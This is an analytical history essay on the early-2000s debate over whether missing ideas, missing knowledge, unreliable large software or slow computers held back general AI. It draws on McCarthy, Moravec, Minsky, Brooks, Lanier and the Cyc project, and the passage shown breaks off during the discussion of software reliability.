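# Programming or computing power: the early-2000s debate over what held back general AI

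## The claim, and the state of AI and computers around 2003

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. By 2003 the field was about fifty years old. It had produced programs that played chess at world-champion level, took dictation and sorted web pages by topic, but each was useless outside its own task. Nobody had produced a general AI, meaning a machine able to learn and solve problems across roughly the range that people can (most texts of the time call this "human-level AI"). Many researchers blamed a programming bottleneck, meaning that nobody knew what program to write and faster computers would not help. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) argued in *Robots, After All* that computers had been far too slow and that their speed had determined how fast the field progressed.

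The debate mattered for predicting when general AI would arrive. If the obstacle was computing speed, people could estimate an approximate date by extrapolating the speed of computers a decade or two ahead, but they had no such way to estimate when someone would find the missing ideas.

Neither camp could define intelligence without referring to people. Edward Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, glossed the word as "people thinking". John McCarthy (2007), who had helped to found the field and had named it, explained why in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laymen. Researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. This admission lends some support to the programming side, since it is hard to write a procedure that one cannot describe.

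### Computers in 2003

People in the debate measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. One instruction is an elementary step, about as much work as adding two ten-digit numbers. Computing power means how many of these steps a machine performs each second, with enough memory to match. Memory got less attention. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which the journal *Futures* printed in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) thought speed was a tighter limit than memory.

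An ordinary PC of 2003 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second, by Moravec's figure. Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of 2000 at about 10 million MIPS, and IBM was then planning Blue Gene, a machine of more than a billion MIPS, for around 2005. At the growth rate Bostrom used, a doubling every eighteen months to two years, the fastest machine of 2003 would have run at roughly 30 to 40 million MIPS. That is tens of thousands of times the speed of a PC, so calling "the computers of 2003" fast enough or too slow is ambiguous without saying which kind is meant.

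That growth is known as Moore's law. Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles every one to two years, but computing power per dollar has risen at roughly the same rate. Moore's law is only an observed regularity, and Bostrom pointed out that it could stop holding at any time. Moravec thought growth had sped up, from a doubling every two years before 1980 to every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Ten yearly doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand, which fits his report that the computers available to research robots went from about 1 MIPS to 1,000 after decades without growth.

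Researchers use FLOP to measure the total computation that went into making a program, rather than a computer's speed. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A 1,000-MIPS PC running for a year executes about 3 × 10¹⁶ instructions, which is a reasonable first estimate of the number of FLOP one person with one PC could use in that time.

### What programs could and could not do

The programs for chess, AI's showpiece, used game-tree search. A program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those and so on, scores the positions it reaches (by counting pieces, say), and picks the move that guarantees the best score whatever the opponent does. Chess has too many possible lines of play to search to the end, about 10¹²⁰ according to Daphne Koller and Alan Biermann in the National Research Council's *Achieving Intelligence* (2004), so every program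 has to stop at some depth and rely on its scoring. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. According to McCarthy, a machine costing a few hundred dollars could play at master level, but he rated Go programs "very bad players, in spite of considerable effort".

Other programs learned from examples. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher writing in the same National Research Council chapter, describes one that sorts web pages into classes such as personal home pages and product descriptions. People first label some hundreds or thousands of pages by hand. The computer then uses these pages to estimate how often each word appears in each class, which for 100,000 English words and two classes comes to 200,000 numbers. These numbers are the program's parameters, and setting them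 is called training. When the finished program runs, it counts the words on a new page and picks the class that fits them best. Training usually costs far more than any single use, though in Mitchell's case the main expense was the people who did the labelling, and computer time added very little.

A neural network goes through the same stages. It is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. In 2003 this was one learning method among several. McCarthy mentioned it in a single line, and complained that almost all learning systems could represent information only in very limited ways.

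Whether computers were fast enough has to be asked separately for training and running, because a machine might be fast enough to run a general AI but far too slow to train one. Learning also means that people need to know less about how to do a task to get a machine to do it. Mitchell remarks that trained text classifiers are often more accurate than hand-written ones, because people generally don't know the rule themselves.

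Better methods could improve results on the same computer. Mitchell and his colleague Avrim Blum trained two classifiers, one on the words of a web page and one on the words of the links that lead to it, and let each label new examples for the other. With 12 labelled pages and 788 unlabelled ones, they cut the error rate from 11 percent to 5. A gain like this from a better program is algorithmic progress. It is usually measured by how much less computation a newer program needs to reach the same result, but Blum and Mitchell's method mostly saved human labour.

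Speech recognition worked within limits. Given a sound *a*, a recogniser chooses the sentence *s* that maximises P(*a*|*s*) × P(*s*). The first factor is the probability of the sound if someone spoke that sentence. The second is the probability of the sentence occurring in the language, which programs estimated from at least tens of millions of words of text. Products on the market could transcribe continuous speech over a large vocabulary, and United Airlines used a simpler system to take flight numbers and city names over the telephone. But McCarthy observed that most people who could have given their computers spoken commands had gone back to the keyboard and mouse. Lillian Lee, who wrote the National Research Council's account of language processing, judged the transcription programs "a long way from engaging in true language understanding".

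Lee illustrates the difficulty with a 1985 advertisement from the aerospace manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which promised "a computer that understands you like your mother". This could mean that the computer understands you as well as your mother does, that it understands that you like your mother, or that it understands you as well as it understands her. Readers settle on the first meaning at once because they know what advertisements are for. That is common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and expectations that people use without noticing, such as that water is wet. McCarthy named it as the area in which AI was farthest from the human level. He called the collection of facts in Cyc, the largest attempt to write such knowledge down for a machine, "large but spotty". Programs could handle language only in very limited domains and could not learn much by reading.

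Robots had improved quickly. By Moravec's account, experimental vehicles had driven themselves, mostly unaided, across entire countries, and the best indoor robots of the 1990s could navigate office hallways for days before getting confused. Customers wanted robots that could run for closer to six months without trouble, and they rejected machines that had worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot.

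### Three versions of the claim, and two strengths

"Nobody knows how to program it" covered three complaints that are worth keeping apart.

One version was that researchers lacked some fundamental principles of thought, and that no amount of work with existing methods would produce general AI until somebody found those principles. McCarthy held this view.

Another version of the claim was that programs lacked knowledge. Its defenders said that programs could already deduce, generalise and draw analogies well enough, but lacked the enormous stock of facts those methods needed, which people would have to spend years writing down. This version is more vulnerable than the others to the objection that faster machines could solve the problem, because if a program could extract facts from text by itself, a faster computer could acquire more knowledge. In 2003 no program read well enough to do this,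 though the statistical methods that Lee described already extracted a more limited kind of knowledge, about which words go together, from very large bodies of text.

The remaining complaint was that a general AI would presumably be a huge piece of software, and people could not make huge pieces of software work reliably, whatever ideas and facts they had. AI researchers had experienced something similar. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites Danny Hillis's recollection that AI was in "explosive growth" when he arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, but that a few years later the methods that had worked well in demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. This recollection supports the complaint about size and the complaint about missing ideas equally well, since a method may fail on larger problems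 because it was the wrong method.

Any of these complaints can take a strong or a weak form. The strong form is that existing computers were already fast enough. McCarthy went further, saying he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The same sentence appears in an earlier version of his text, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), so the computers he meant date from 1970 in that version and 1977 in the later one. The difference matters little, because Moravec puts the computers of AI laboratories at about 1 MIPS throughout those years. McCarthy was in effect claiming that a computer with a thousandth of the power of a 2003 PC would be enough.

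In the weak form of the claim, general AI would need more speed, but speed was not the main obstacle. Bostrom rejected the strong form but still took the programming problem seriously. He called the hardware of the 1960s and 1970s "pitifully inadequate" and expected sufficient hardware within a couple of decades, but he found it much harder to say how long the software would take.

The two forms of the claim need different evidence. According to the strong form, there is a program that would be a general AI on a slow machine. Fifty years of failing to find it do not refute this. Settling the question would require either producing the program or showing that the job needs more operations than the machine can supply. The weak form concerns what actually held researchers up, so it can be tested against the history of each field. A field is compute-limited if faster machines alone improve its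 results, and knowledge-limited if progress depends on what the programs know or how people design them.

### How many researchers held it

McCarthy provides the best evidence of what most researchers thought. He wrote that "most AI researchers believe that new fundamental ideas are required", and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. The sentence appears in both the 2000 and 2007 versions of his text, on either side of 2003. But he was only one man, though very well placed, and he agreed with the majority he was describing. He also warned at the outset that not all the opinions in his text were consensus. His statement is also weaker than the claim that programming was the bottleneck, because a researcher can believe both that new ideas are necessary and that computers are too slow. McCarthy mentioned that "some people" believed both. He attributed to "a few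 people" the idea that programs of the existing kind would suffice, given vast collections of facts. He presented the strong form of the programming claim as his own opinion and did not say that anyone else shared it.

Moravec's 2003 article is decent evidence that the strong form of the claim was once common, but poor evidence about opinion in 2003. He wrote of a "dominant opinion in the AI labs" that, with the right program, 1 MIPS could match any human skill. But he was explaining why earlier researchers had not looked for faster machines. He traced the opinion to the early days of computing, when one machine did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and said that it "remained defensible in the 1970s". He was also describing his opponents, and he excepted the few people then working on vision and robotics, to whom 1 MIPS was obviously far too little.

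Older statements show at least that prominent people had long held this view. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy called in 1977 for "conceptual breakthroughs" that might take anywhere from five to 500 years. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the commercial AI systems of the day ran largely on twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computing had made practical, and that real advances would require breakthroughs in programming.

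Published forecasts give a different impression. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power. This pattern probably reflects who had a reason to publish a forecast more than it reflects what most people thought. Researchers who were waiting for a new idea had no comparable trend from which to predict a date.

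No survey can show what the majority believed in 2003, so the claim of a majority rests on what participants said about one another. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of twenty surveys on the timing of human-level AI kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes none between 1972 and 2005. Later surveys were mostly about when it would arrive.

At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of 89 who voted, five said that they already did and 19 said never. All but five therefore thought that the understanding was still missing. But the question was about the brain, which a general AI need not imitate, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cautions that many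 of the voters were probably students.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a conference on general AI and asked, among other things, how funding of $100 billion a year would affect progress. Most did not expect a large benefit, and many said the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers. Since money buys computers, this suggests that they did not see computing speed as the main obstacle. But the group was tiny, its members had chosen to work on general AI, and they were not asked about hardware directly. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, did not ask their 35 respondents about hardware directly either. They did ask for milestones that would signal human-level AI within five years, and one answer mentioned very cheap computing, another agreement on the core algorithms of the brain.

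The closest survey was in 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which lines of research might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. About a third of those invited responded, 170 in all. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, faster computing hardware came fifth of seventeen options with 37.3 percent, and 32.5 percent chose methods that were still completely unknown. Respondents could choose any number of options, so the results don't show whether those who chose hardware thought it a bigger obstacle than the programs.

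## The case that ideas and common-sense knowledge were missing

McCarthy argued across several answers in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. He made the same argument in the 2000 and 2007 versions.

### McCarthy's argument

The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only quantitatively, which McCarthy took to mean in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories. McCarthy thought the reverse was true of computers. They had plenty of speed and memory, but their abilities depended on which mechanisms their designers understood well enough to program.

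His evidence was that programs had uneven abilities. A child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, but even a very limited computer can repeat digits and may be able to do little else. Programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers and lacked others that two-year-olds have. If the problem were that computers were too slow, one would expect programs to do what a small child can do before they could do algebra.

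McCarthy concluded from this that whenever people do a task better than computers, or computers need a great deal of computation to do it as well, the programs' designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. Chess programs, one of his examples, made up for a missing mechanism with thousands or millions of times as much computation. By this rule, a researcher who asks for a faster computer usually doesn't understand the task. Someone who did would need far less computing, and if that is true of everything people can do, an old computer might be enough for all of it. McCarthy gave no figures for this last step.

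The rule treats people's ability to do something as proof that it can be done with little computing, but nobody in 2003 knew how much computing a brain does. If recognising a face takes the brain the equivalent of millions of MIPS, then a program that needs millions of MIPS to do it is not wasteful, and its designers may understand the task perfectly well. Moravec explained the unevenness in a similar way, arguing that the things that come easily to people are mostly unconscious and take an enormous amount of computing. McCarthy's observations are therefore consistent with both sides of the debate, and his conclusion follows only if human thinking takes little computing.

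McCarthy had a stronger case when he pointed to particular ideas that AI had lacked. In everyday reasoning, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Someone who hears about a bird assumes that it can fly, then drops the assumption on hearing that the bird is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because new facts never remove a conclusion already drawn, and running it on a faster computer wouldn't change that. The problem required a new logic in which conclusions can be provisional, and McCarthy invented one, called circumscription, in 1978. He thought that common sense needed more inventions of this kind.

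MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, shows the same difficulty in a working system. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users observed its limits. It represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events happening in time. The experts its designers interviewed knew about all of these, but the designers had to fit what they learned into a framework that left these things out. A computer a thousand times faster would have produced the same advice sooner, but it would not have added the missing knowledge.

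In the abstract of a lecture he gave in 2000, McCarthy divided the unsolved problems into two groups. Epistemological problems concern what a program can know about the world, how to express it and how to reason about it correctly. Heuristic problems arise when a program knows enough to reach its goal but still has to find the right sequence among many possible steps. Speed is irrelevant to the epistemological problems as he described them, and it helps with the heuristic ones less than one might think. If a program has 30 options at each step, looking two steps further ahead multiplies the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further. This is a good reason to look for better ways of choosing among the options, but it doesn't show that the best possible way would run on a computer from 1970.

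### Minsky: programs with only one way to think

Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed that programs lacked common sense but explained it differently. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) observed that a typical program has one way of dealing with a problem and gets completely stuck when that fails, whereas a person tries another approach or changes the subject.

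Minsky gave examples of how much people know without noticing. Someone who reads that Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips infers that "he" is Fred, that the two are in a restaurant and a few feet apart, that Fred wants potato chips, not wood chips, that he expects one portion within minutes, and that the waiter understands all this too. Any child knows that you can pull something with a string but not push it, and that people get annoyed if you steal their string. Minsky thought that the thousand or so most common words must each link to thousands of other ideas, which makes millions of pieces of knowledge. He thought that seeing, handling things and dealing with other people each need about as many again.

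Besides the lack of common-sense knowledge, Minsky blamed the standard approach to writing a program, which was to find the best way to represent a problem, the best way to represent the knowledge it needs and the best procedure for solving problems like it. This approach had produced millions of specialised programs, each useless outside its own job. He wanted programs to hold several representations of the same thing and switch between them, which requires detecting when a method is starting to fail and choosing which one to try next.

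For that last part, Minsky sketched a theory based on how many causes a situation has and how large an effect each cause has. Statistical methods and neural networks suit problems with many small causes, such as the millions of tiny fibres in a mattress that hold up a sleeper, where nobody would notice if one vanished. Logical reasoning works better when there are a few large causes, such as the four legs of a bed, where removing one makes a great difference. When many causes each have large effects, hardly any method works, and the best hope is to find another way of describing the problem. Minsky admitted that little was known about the subject, but his proposal makes clear that he thought the missing piece was a design for choosing among methods that mostly existed already.

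His complaints reached a wider public in 2003. *AI* (*Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 2006) quotes him telling a Boston University audience in 2003 that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s." He singled out the builders of expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply specialists' rules, because they started afresh with every new problem and neglected common sense. He was unhappy with what a *Wired* reporter had left out of an interview with him, and on 14 May 2003 he joined an online discussion, *"Father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003), opened by a user called rick++, and posted roughly what he had told the reporter.

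Minsky argued in his post that programs lacked common-sense knowledge and that programmers used techniques that made it almost impossible for a program to reflect on its own performance. He also criticised other approaches in the field. He said that "baby machines", which were supposed to learn from experience, had failed because they started with inadequate ways of learning. Neural networks and programs that evolved by mutation and selection had solved interesting problems but could not analyse what they had done. Systems based on logic were, in his view, too precise to reason by analogy. He called university robot projects an "epidemic" that mostly wasted students' time on techniques whose limits people had understood decades before. He never mentioned that computers might be too slow.

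He was just as confident four years later, when he told the magazine Discover that with five good programmers he could probably build a machine that switched between ways of thinking in three to five years. He said he lacked funding for the programmers. The estimate is hard to believe, given how long he had been working on the theory, but it shows that he did not think he had to wait for better hardware.

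A two-day meeting on common sense in the Virgin Islands produced a more modest plan. *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, the report by Minsky, Singh and the philosopher Aaron Sloman, says that most researchers had given up on common sense and that each had developed some special technique that did poorly at almost everything else. Sloman proposed a graded series of tests. In the simplest, someone climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a high shelf. In later ones the ladder is in the wrong place, is too short, or has loose rungs. Asked why he is climbing, the climber should answer "To get the box." It would also be true that he wants to increase his height above the floor, but no sensible person would give that answer. The participants argued at length about whether working with such a small world would let them avoid collecting a mass of everyday facts. Some thought that even children playing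 with blocks would need hundreds of thousands or millions of such facts.

Minsky gave a figure that bears on hardware. He wrote that no repeatable experiment had shown anyone memorising more than about one bit every two seconds over a long session. That is roughly 2 megabytes a year, or 40 megabytes by the age of twenty, which an ordinary PC of 2003 could easily store. But the figure measures only what people can recite afterwards, which excludes most of what they use to see or walk and whatever they are born with. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who commented on Moravec's work in 1998, counted one byte for each connection between brain cells and arrived at 10¹⁴ bytes, more than two million times as much. With estimates this far apart, nobody could claim to know that the computers of the time had more than enough memory.

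### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began work in Texas on Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge directly. His staff wrote down everyday facts one at a time in CycL, a formal language that a computer could reason with. Minsky, who thought Lenat was the only major researcher working seriously on the problem, called the process "meticulous" and "tedious".

Cyc was based on the idea that ordinary programs are brittle because they have no knowledge outside their own subject. If every program could consult the same store of general knowledge, a medical system could use the fact that patients can die, and a shopping system could use the fact that dead people stop buying things. Cyc did contain that last fact, along with the facts that trees are usually outdoors and that a glass of liquid should be carried the right way up. An inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from stored statements,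 combined such facts to answer questions. *Dr. Dobb's Journal* describes a user who asks for pictures of strong and daring men and gets a photograph of a man climbing a cliff. Nobody has to label the photograph "daring" if Cyc has one statement that climbing cliffs is dangerous and another that people who choose to do dangerous things are daring.

Minsky judged in 2003 that Cyc still could not compete with a child of two or three. In 2006 Dr. Dobb's Journal put Cyc at more than a million assertions, and the next year Minsky spoke of a couple of million items. He guessed that a person has perhaps 50 million. Even by his higher count for Cyc, Lenat's staff had averaged fewer than 90,000 items a year, and at that rate they would have needed over five hundred more years to reach 50 million.

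Cyc's slow pace is good evidence that knowledge was a real obstacle, and that faster computers did not speed up the work of typing in facts. The programming side could fairly say that labour limited Cyc. But people had to enter the facts only because no program could collect them, and the two sides disagreed about whether a faster computer would have changed that.

### Brooks's four explanations

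Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the same MIT laboratory, considered the possibilities more openly than either McCarthy or Minsky. His *Nature* essay *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, 2001) started from a puzzle about both AI and artificial life, the study of computer models of evolution, reproduction and growth. Models of fluids, materials, the motion of planets and nuclear explosions gave accurate predictions, but models of living things never worked as well as the originals. Brooks listed four things that might be wrong.

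Brooks thought it unlikely that a few wrong parameters were holding the field back, because somebody would by then have stumbled on a combination that worked far better than the rest. Neural networks might, for example, have needed five layers of artificial neurons instead of the standard three, or artificial evolution might have worked much better with populations of 100,000 than with the usual thousand or fewer.

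The models might have been too simple, in which case researchers already had all the necessary ideas and components and had just not combined enough of them. Brooks conceded that this was possible, but found it hard to believe of so many different aspects of biology at once.

Brooks did not dismiss the possibility that computers were still too slow, and he had a recent example. Garry Kasparov had said that Deep Blue seemed to play as though it had a plan, although it was essentially the same kind of program he had played in the 1980s, with more computing power. Brooks wrote that the same might happen with models of intelligence if researchers could get enough computing power. He also said outright that a lack of it had been part of the problem in AI's early years.

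Another possibility was that the models lacked something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. Brooks gave this possibility far more space than the others and explained it with an analogy. If people who did not quite understand physics simulated elastic objects and left out mass, the objects would fall correctly, and the mistake would show only when they collided. Neither adjusting the other parameters nor using a faster computer would fix it.

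Brooks mentioned two proposals for what might be missing. The physicist Roger Penrose looked for the source of consciousness in quantum effects inside nerve cells, and the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a new fundamental property of matter. Brooks seemed more attracted to the idea of some new mathematics, which would leave physics as it is. He imagined a society, isolated for a hundred years, that has never invented computers and finds a working one. He strongly suspected that its scientists, however long they measured the machine's electrical signals, would have to reinvent the notion of computation before they could explain it. Yet a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned that notion in a few days. The missing idea might be just as simple, but nobody would find it by measuring more carefully.

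Brooks had reasons besides the analogies to take this possibility seriously. Vision programs of 2001 could hardly separate an object from its background, read a facial expression or tell living things from lifeless ones, and such a general weakness suggests that some organising principle is missing. But researchers had already tried several new branches of mathematics, including chaos theory, catastrophe theory and wavelets, and none had improved the models as much as they hoped. Brooks wrote that nobody could foresee whether the missing principle would be discovered.

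The items on the list are not independent. A population of 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computing per generation as a population of 1,000. A network with more layers takes longer to train, and so does a model with more parts. When Brooks says that somebody would have stumbled on the right parameters by now, he assumes that people had enough computing power to try them. If their computers were too slow, what looks like a missing idea could be a wrong parameter that nobody could correct.

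### Whether an unknown program shows that speed was no obstacle

The whole case for missing ideas has the same problem. Not knowing what program to write doesn't show that computers are fast enough, since both ideas and computing power could be lacking. The two shortages may also be connected, because researchers mostly find out what works by running programs and looking at the results.

Brooks gives the example of the vision researchers David Marr and Ellen Hildreth, who in the late 1970s needed ten minutes of computer time to find the edges in a single image. At that rate, testing an idea on a thousand images would take a week of continuous computing. By 2001, vision systems could track several moving objects at 30 frames a second, which is a thousand images in about half a minute. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but researchers can test far more ideas when each test takes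 half a minute instead of a week. An idea that works only after training on a million images would have been impossible to test in 1978.

McCarthy's side had an answer to this, at least for the subjects its members worked on. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that progress had kept pace with computers in fields such as chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields were limited by computing power. These researchers had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, and they attributed slow progress there to the amount of knowledge people had to write down. If they were right, there is no reason to expect progress in those fields to speed up with the hardware.

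Hanson meant this as an objection to Moravec, and it is a good one, but it also weakens the testimony of the researchers he describes. People who have spent their careers on problems chosen because they need little computing will seldom run into the limits of their computers. We would therefore expect them to find that speed was not the obstacle, whether or not it was holding back general AI. To settle the matter, someone would need to have tried large amounts of computing in a knowledge-limited field and found them useless.

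Japan's Fifth Generation project looks like such a trial. The country's trade ministry launched it in 1982, and over the next decade its engineers built computers in which many processors drew logical inferences at the same time. They hoped to build machines that could reason and converse. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, cited the project as an example of an effort that gained speed but achieved little with it.

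The example is fair evidence against the strong claim that speed alone produces intelligence, but weaker evidence on whether speed was necessary. The engineers had committed to logic programming from the start, so they tested faster machines with one family of programs, which McCarthy and Minsky would both have said lacked the needed ideas. Moravec estimated that general AI required about 100 million MIPS, far beyond any machine of the 1980s. Both camps would therefore have predicted the disappointment.

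Researchers also could not always get a machine's rated speed in practice. Several AI laboratories received the Connection Machine CM-2, with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled trying to run his robot's mapping program on one in 1992. He tried half a dozen ways of arranging the work but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors took so long to pass data to one another. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. He said that other users had the same trouble and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. In practice, each machine gave researchers only about as much computing power as two desktop workstations, though an observer could easily have concluded that they had been given great computing power and had no use for it.

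None of this shows that McCarthy was wrong about the ideas. But without knowing the right program, he could not know how fast a computer it would need. An efficient program for common sense might have existed all along, as he believed, but that is not what researchers later found.

### What became of the missing knowledge

Lenat's staff kept writing down facts for decades. In *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) estimated that forty years of the project had amounted to about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and concluded that the system had never reached intellectual maturity. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but this never happened on the scale he had hoped for.

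Cyc's outcome counts against the few researchers who thought a vast collection of facts would be enough, and fits better with the view of McCarthy's majority, who wanted new ideas. The project had grown more than tenfold since Minsky compared it unfavourably with a small child, but it had not become anything like a general AI. A defender can reply that its 30 million facts are still short of Minsky's 50 million.

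Language models eventually supplied the missing common-sense knowledge. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Nobody programs in the fact that liquids pour, but the network will better predict how a sentence about someone turning a full glass upside down continues if its connections somehow reflect that fact. Training strengthens whatever connections improve the predictions.

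Minsky had considered a similar idea in 2000, a system that would search the whole web for the knowledge it needed, and had argued that it would fail. Much common-sense knowledge, he wrote, was so obvious that nobody had ever recorded it. He added that a machine could not learn something until it had a suitable way to represent it, and could not find a suitable representation until it already knew a good deal. He allowed that a simple evolutionary process could in principle overcome this last difficulty, but thought it would take "great spans of time".

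The parenthetical remark turned out to matter more than the objections. Training a neural network differs from biological evolution, but it also starts with something simple and reaches useful representations through an enormous number of small changes. On a computer, what Minsky called great spans of time become a number of operations, which faster machines finish sooner. Facts that nobody had recorded can be inferred from what people did write. People seldom write that a string is no good for pushing, but they write a great deal about what they do with string, which implies it.

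Researchers measured the improvement with Winograd schemas, a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, and Levesque expected a program to need knowledge about trophies, suitcases and fitting one thing inside another. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, not far above guessing. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that by 2019 several systems exceeded 90 percent. All were language models given some further training on problems of this type.

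A program might still score highly by using simple associations between words, without much common-sense knowledge. To reduce that risk, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) assembled about 44,000 problems in the same style and filtered out those that a program could answer from such associations. The best models of the day then scored between 59 and 79 percent, depending on how many examples they had trained on, while people scored 94 percent. So part of the early success came from flaws in the test, though 79 percent on the filtered problems is too high to be the result of guessing.

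This history poses a problem for one part of McCarthy's argument. He had said that the abilities of programs correspond to the mechanisms that designers understand well enough to put in. The designers of language models put in a learning procedure that they understood well, but they did not write in any mechanism for working out what fits inside a suitcase, and could not have said what that mechanism was. By McCarthy's rule, the vast computation used to train such a model still demonstrates ignorance, and perhaps it does. But the practical question in 2003 was whether that ignorance would stop people from building the machine, and it did not, as long as they had the computing power. McCarthy was right that a machine that improves by reading would eventually work. He had also complained that learning programs could represent too little. Newer networks can represent far more, because of new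 designs as well as faster machines.

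## The case that large programs could not be made reliable enough

The argument that people could not make huge programs work would still have applied if researchers had found every idea McCarthy thought was missing and collected every fact Minsky wanted. Its proponents mostly based it on ordinary software, such as word processors and operating systems, and did not rely on any theory of intelligence.

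### Lanier's reverse Moore's law

The computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier made the fullest version of this case in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was answering Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others who expected computers to overtake people within a few decades. Lanier didn't dispute that hardware was improving exponentially. But he argued that before computers could design their own successors, people would have to write the program that started the process, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that they could.

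He thought software followed a "reverse Moore's Law". As processors got faster and memory got cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the gain. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 this took about an hour. In 2000, on a laptop that was much faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. He admitted that the "law" was not entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had all improved.

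Part of Lanier's explanation was mathematical. With many procedures, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. If a procedure compares every item with every other, for example, a hundred times as many items take 10,000 times as many steps, so even a computer a hundred times faster would need a hundred times as long to finish. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them, and Lanier blamed this for some of the delay.

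These explanations weaken the example. The new laptop was presumably indexing far more files, and would have indexed the files of 1990 quickly. So the example shows that people's demands outgrew their hardware, but it is little evidence of whether programmers were doing worse work.

Lanier's more serious complaint is that software "breaks before it bends." A single wrong character can stop a million-line program, so every part has to be exactly right, including its connections to code that other people wrote years earlier for another purpose. As a program grows, old code makes up more of it, and small incompatibilities multiply. Programmers could plan ahead to spare their successors this trouble, but planning takes time, and fast-improving hardware pushes companies to release new versions quickly.

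Some early software decisions become practically impossible to undo. Lanier (2001), in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, gave the example of the computer file. Until the early 1980s some designers thought files were a bad idea and wanted one large database instead, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh had no files. Then Unix, Apple and Microsoft all settled on files, and teachers stopped presenting the file as something people had invented. Lanier also knew how long it took to get one ambitious program right, since the first surgical simulation had needed 18 years and 5,000 patients before anyone could test whether it was usable.

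This evidence does not rule out that better programmers could write more reliable software. Lanier asked whether software became unwieldy because of human error or because the difficulty was intrinsic. He claimed only "metaphorical support", from biology, for the second possibility. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He suspected a general trade-off, in which the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. He thought this was a reason to doubt some colleagues' idea that a neural network running on the Linux operating system might grow with Moore's law until it could rewrite Linux.

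Lanier also rejected AI on grounds that have nothing to do with the size of programs. He believed that subjective experience is real and that deciding whether to extend empathy to computers is a matter of faith, and he chose not to extend it. He thought that a computer could pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by corresponding with both, simply because people had made themselves stupider. People already borrowed money they didn't need, he said, to satisfy the programs that rate their credit. He asked readers to judge these views separately from his point that real computers behave differently from ideal ones.

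### Ravetz's version and Bostrom's reply

The philosopher of science Jerry Ravetz made a similar point in 2003, in one of the commentaries that *Futures* published on Bostrom's article. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom quotes him as writing that fantasies about machines getting smarter and smarter "are quickly cured by an acquaintance with" discussions of malfunctioning IT systems. Bostrom took this to be Lanier's argument that complex software becomes so bulky and buggy that it cancels out the gains from faster computers.

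To establish that, Ravetz would have needed to show that the failures grow faster than the benefits, not just that malfunctions occur. An airline whose booking system fails twice a year can still book far more passengers than it could on paper.

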